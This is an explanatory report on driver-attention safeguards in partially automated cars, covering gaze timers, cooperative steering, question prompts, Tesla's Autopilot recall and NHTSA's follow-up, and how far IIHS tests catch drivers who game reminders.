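There is little evidence on how drivers adapt to a combined check. In the simulator experiment by Cabrall and colleagues, people supervising automation responded to hazards better with a hand on the wheel than with both hands off. But in the Volvo Cars track experiments, holding the wheel didn't make people steer earlier or crash less.

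How long a driver must look at the road before the gaze timer resets may matter as much as which sensors the car has. In the invented example of a five-second timer, a driver who looked down for 4.5 seconds and up for half a second watched the road 10% of the time. If the timer reset only after four unbroken seconds of looking at the road, the same driver would have to watch it for 4 of every 8.5 seconds, or 47% of the time. Cabrall and colleagues had planned a two-second rule, which pilot tests had suggested was more practical, but a software fault left them with a four-second rule like this one. Requiring a longer look makes gaming less worthwhile, but it annoys careful drivers who keep checking their mirrors, unless the software counts mirrors as part of the road.

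### Steering that the driver can share

Autopilot's lane centering switched off when the driver steered against it. In a cooperative system, lane centering stays on while the driver steers within the lane, so drivers can hold the wheel properly without switching it off.

IIHS surveyed 1,260 owners of Ford, Nissan, GM and Tesla vehicles in a study it announced in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). At the time, Ford's and Nissan's systems were cooperative, meaning they allowed some manual steering, but GM's and Tesla's weren't. Owners with cooperative systems were 40% to 48% less inclined to let go of the wheel in awkward situations, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*.

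That is a large difference, but it comes from an online survey, not from observed driving. The comparison is also between brands, and GM sells Super Cruise as a hands-free system, so its owners have less reason to reach for the wheel however the steering feels. Most owners in all four groups thought their own system was cooperative. If Tesla and GM owners believed that, their reluctance to steer can't come from knowing that steering would switch the system off. It could still come from habit, if the car has resisted them often enough.

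Stronger evidence comes from crashes. NHTSA found that Autopilot resisted manual steering and then switched off its lane centering, while the other makers' systems it compared paused and resumed by themselves. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 55 crashes in which the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them, the crash happened less than five seconds after the steering switched off.

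Shared steering is also cheap, and 11 of the 14 systems in the IIHS ratings already do it well. But it only makes honest compliance easier. The Volvo drivers in group C could steer a little without losing lane centering, yet still spent much of their automated driving on other tasks.

### Questions about the road ahead

A driver can clear a reminder by tugging the steering wheel without paying attention to the road, but answering a question about the road might require attention. Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng of North Carolina State University tested this idea in two simulator experiments, which Shipman describes in *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer*. Their prompts combined a sound with a text question such as "Is the speed limit still 55 miles per hour?"

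In the first experiment, 24 people went on six drives and could do other things during them. They had to take over at some point in every drive, and did so fastest when they were answering questions about driving. Even unrelated questions, such as whether they had eaten breakfast, worked better than no questions.

Bai and Feng then repeated the drives with 24 different people and paid them for solving anagrams on their phones. Performance fell in every condition, and the prompts made almost no difference. Feng argues that boredom and overload both hurt supervision, so a prompt helps a bored driver but gives an overloaded one another thing to do.

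This is a serious limitation, because a driver absorbed in a phone is the one a reminder most needs to reach. It may not be decisive, because the experiment paid people to keep working on the anagrams, while a real driver can put down a message without losing anything. Some messages are hard to put down too, though.

The result also conflicts in part with Mishler and Chen's experiment, in which general-knowledge questions helped people keep spotting hazards and questions about the road scene didn't. The tasks were different, but it's still too early to say that the content of the question is what helps.

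Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether people would learn to game the prompts. Both of Bai and Feng's published examples are yes-or-no questions, and a driver who always answered yes would often be right. To prevent this, the car would have to have the correct answer, vary the question and respond to wrong answers. It could already do this for speed limits, but to answer whether the car behind is too close, a driver must be able to check the mirror safely while reading a screen.

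### Tesla's recall as a field test

Tesla's recall 23V-838 made reminders stricter on about two million cars. It followed an NHTSA investigation, EA22-002, into how well Autopilot kept drivers engaged.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and found 467 relevant. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time to react to, and 14 people died. In another 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automated steering, and in 145 the car left the road on a slippery surface. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), Tesla had combined a "weak driver engagement system" with automation that placed few limits on drivers.

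NHTSA could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, for two to five seconds in 42 and for less than two seconds in eight. In the previous section's simple model, swapping long lapses for short ones makes driving safer if most hazards leave the driver more than about 2.4 seconds. Most hazards in these crashes did, which is some evidence for penalising long lapses. But NHTSA put crashes in this category because an attentive driver could have responded, so the sample over-represents hazards that were visible for a long time.

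NHTSA found that these drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria", but it doesn't say whether they had learned how to pass the check or just happened to pass it.

Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but filed the recall on 12 December 2023 and sent the changes out as a software update.

| Problem | What Tesla changed | Effect on gaming |
|---|---|---|
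| Drivers unaware that the steering is off | Optional single-pull activation, so that overriding the steering also cancels cruise control | None |
| Use away from highways | Stricter attention checks approaching traffic controls | Less free time there |
| Drivers who disengage right after switching on | More monitoring in the first moments | Less free time at the start |
| Disengagement in general | One-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera | A price for escalation and for frequent warnings |
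| Alerts that are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen (Model 3 and Model Y) | Probably an easier cue to follow |

The last change could help or hurt, because drivers who don't notice the icon will see it sooner, but so will drivers who let go of the wheel and wait for it.

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a new one, RQ24-009, into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the agency's reasons. Cars with the update had already crashed 20 times in the same three ways. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates, outside the recall, that seemed to address the same crashes.

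In NHTSA's own tests, engineers found no difference in when warnings began between a car without the update and an updated car with its camera covered, so a driver who covers the camera may face only the old standard. Whatever sensors a car combines, how hard it is to cheat depends on what the car does when one of them stops working. IIHS's tests with a covered camera check for the same weakness.

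Twenty crashes in the first four and a half months after the recall isn't obviously a bad result. That would be between four and five a month, compared with about 17 a month in roughly the year to August 2023, when NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same kinds. This doesn't show that the recall worked, because not every car had the update from the start, crash reports arrive late and NHTSA called its count preliminary. The two rates also can't be compared properly without the number of miles driven.

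NHTSA asked Tesla for the data that would answer the question, which were weekly mileage with and without Autopilot, weekly counts of hands-on-wheel warnings, and every strike and suspension by car. If drivers had responded to the recall by gaming it, the records might show that strikes fell while warnings stayed high. Tesla first replied on 1 July 2024, but NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that Tesla asked for confidential treatment of the entire reply, so there is no public version.

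The query still appears to be open in late 2026, more than two and a half years after it began. By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The query excludes Full Self-Driving, which NHTSA is investigating separately, so even a clear finding would cover only part of how people use Teslas now.

Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the recall did little to solve the problem. He told Transport Topics, for *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, that Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy to see what they could get away with". Tesla's reasons are in the confidential file, so this is one critic's interpretation.

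### Does a published interval become a new target?

Drivers learn how reminders behave from their own cars, not from test protocols, so a published limit of 10 seconds affects them only if the maker builds to it.

Carmakers read test protocols, so a time limit probably leads them to speed up slow systems but also gives them room to delay the alerts in fast ones. IIHS found that Nissan's hands-on system gave its third kind of alert at around 21 seconds, just missing the 20-second limit for the top grade, so Nissan has an obvious reason to cut a second or two. The Lexus system that responded after four seconds would get the same grade for its reminders if it waited until just under 10. There is no sign yet that any carmaker has delayed its alerts in this way.

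A bigger problem is that the IIHS test doesn't cover drivers who game reminders by answering every one. The test driver looks down, picks up the foam block and does nothing until the car slows or 35 seconds have passed, so the test measures how a car responds to someone who ignores it completely. Before the next trial, the driver gets out, locks the car and starts again, so a car that kept a record of repeated lapses within a drive would earn no extra credit.

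IIHS gave the attention reminders in Ford's BlueCruise a good rating, although NTSB investigators found that brief glances at the road reset its gaze timer. The IIHS test doesn't reveal this because the test driver never glances up. BlueCruise's overall rating was poor, but 50 of its 73 demerits were for a different category, which covers things like whether the system works with the seat belt undone or automatic emergency braking switched off.

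A test for gaming would have the driver look down for a few seconds, look up for half a second and repeat this for several minutes. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, comes closer to this because it scores driver-monitoring cameras on repeated short glances away from the road as well as single long ones. UN Regulation 171, which countries that apply UN vehicle rules use to approve partially automated cars, requires the cars to check the driver's engagement and escalate warnings. Makers must meet these requirements to sell under the UN rules, whereas an American maker can ignore a poor IIHS rating.

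IIHS hasn't tightened its test since 2024. In early 2026 it still used the first version of its protocol, and its ratings page still listed the original 14 systems, including Autopilot with software that predates the recall. According to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), Top Safety Pick depends on crash tests, headlights and pedestrian crash prevention. The award doesn't require a safeguard rating, so it gives buyers little information about a car's safeguards.

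### Do stricter reminders drive people away?

The usual objection to these designs is that nagging makes people switch the system off or find a way round it. Surveys only modestly support this objection. Regular users told IIHS that reminders bothered them little and lockouts rather more, but most agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer once they understood the purpose, according to Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving*. In another IIHS survey, most drivers said they would be comfortable with all three kinds of monitoring described, according to NACS, a trade association for convenience stores.

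People who say in a survey that they would accept a lockout may feel differently on a long drive. Better evidence would be what owners did after their cars became stricter. This happened to two million Tesla owners, and NHTSA has asked for the mileage figures that would show whether they used Autopilot less.

Drivers who stop using partial automation because of the reminders may not lose much safety, since crash and claims records show no clear benefit from it and the crash avoidance features still work. Switching off the monitor is a bigger concern with designs like Subaru's, which also watch the driver when no automation is on, because the driver then loses the monitoring on every trip.

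Evasion is the more worrying response. Few of the owners IIHS surveyed admitted to it, but one of the Tesla users Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed had clipped a weight to the wheel to stop the reminders. The low satisfaction with the eyes-only backup in the Delft simulator also suggests that false alarms make drivers want to do this. A maker that wants to be stricter would probably do best to fix the false alarms first, since drivers who get reminders only when they have stopped supervising have less reason to resent them.
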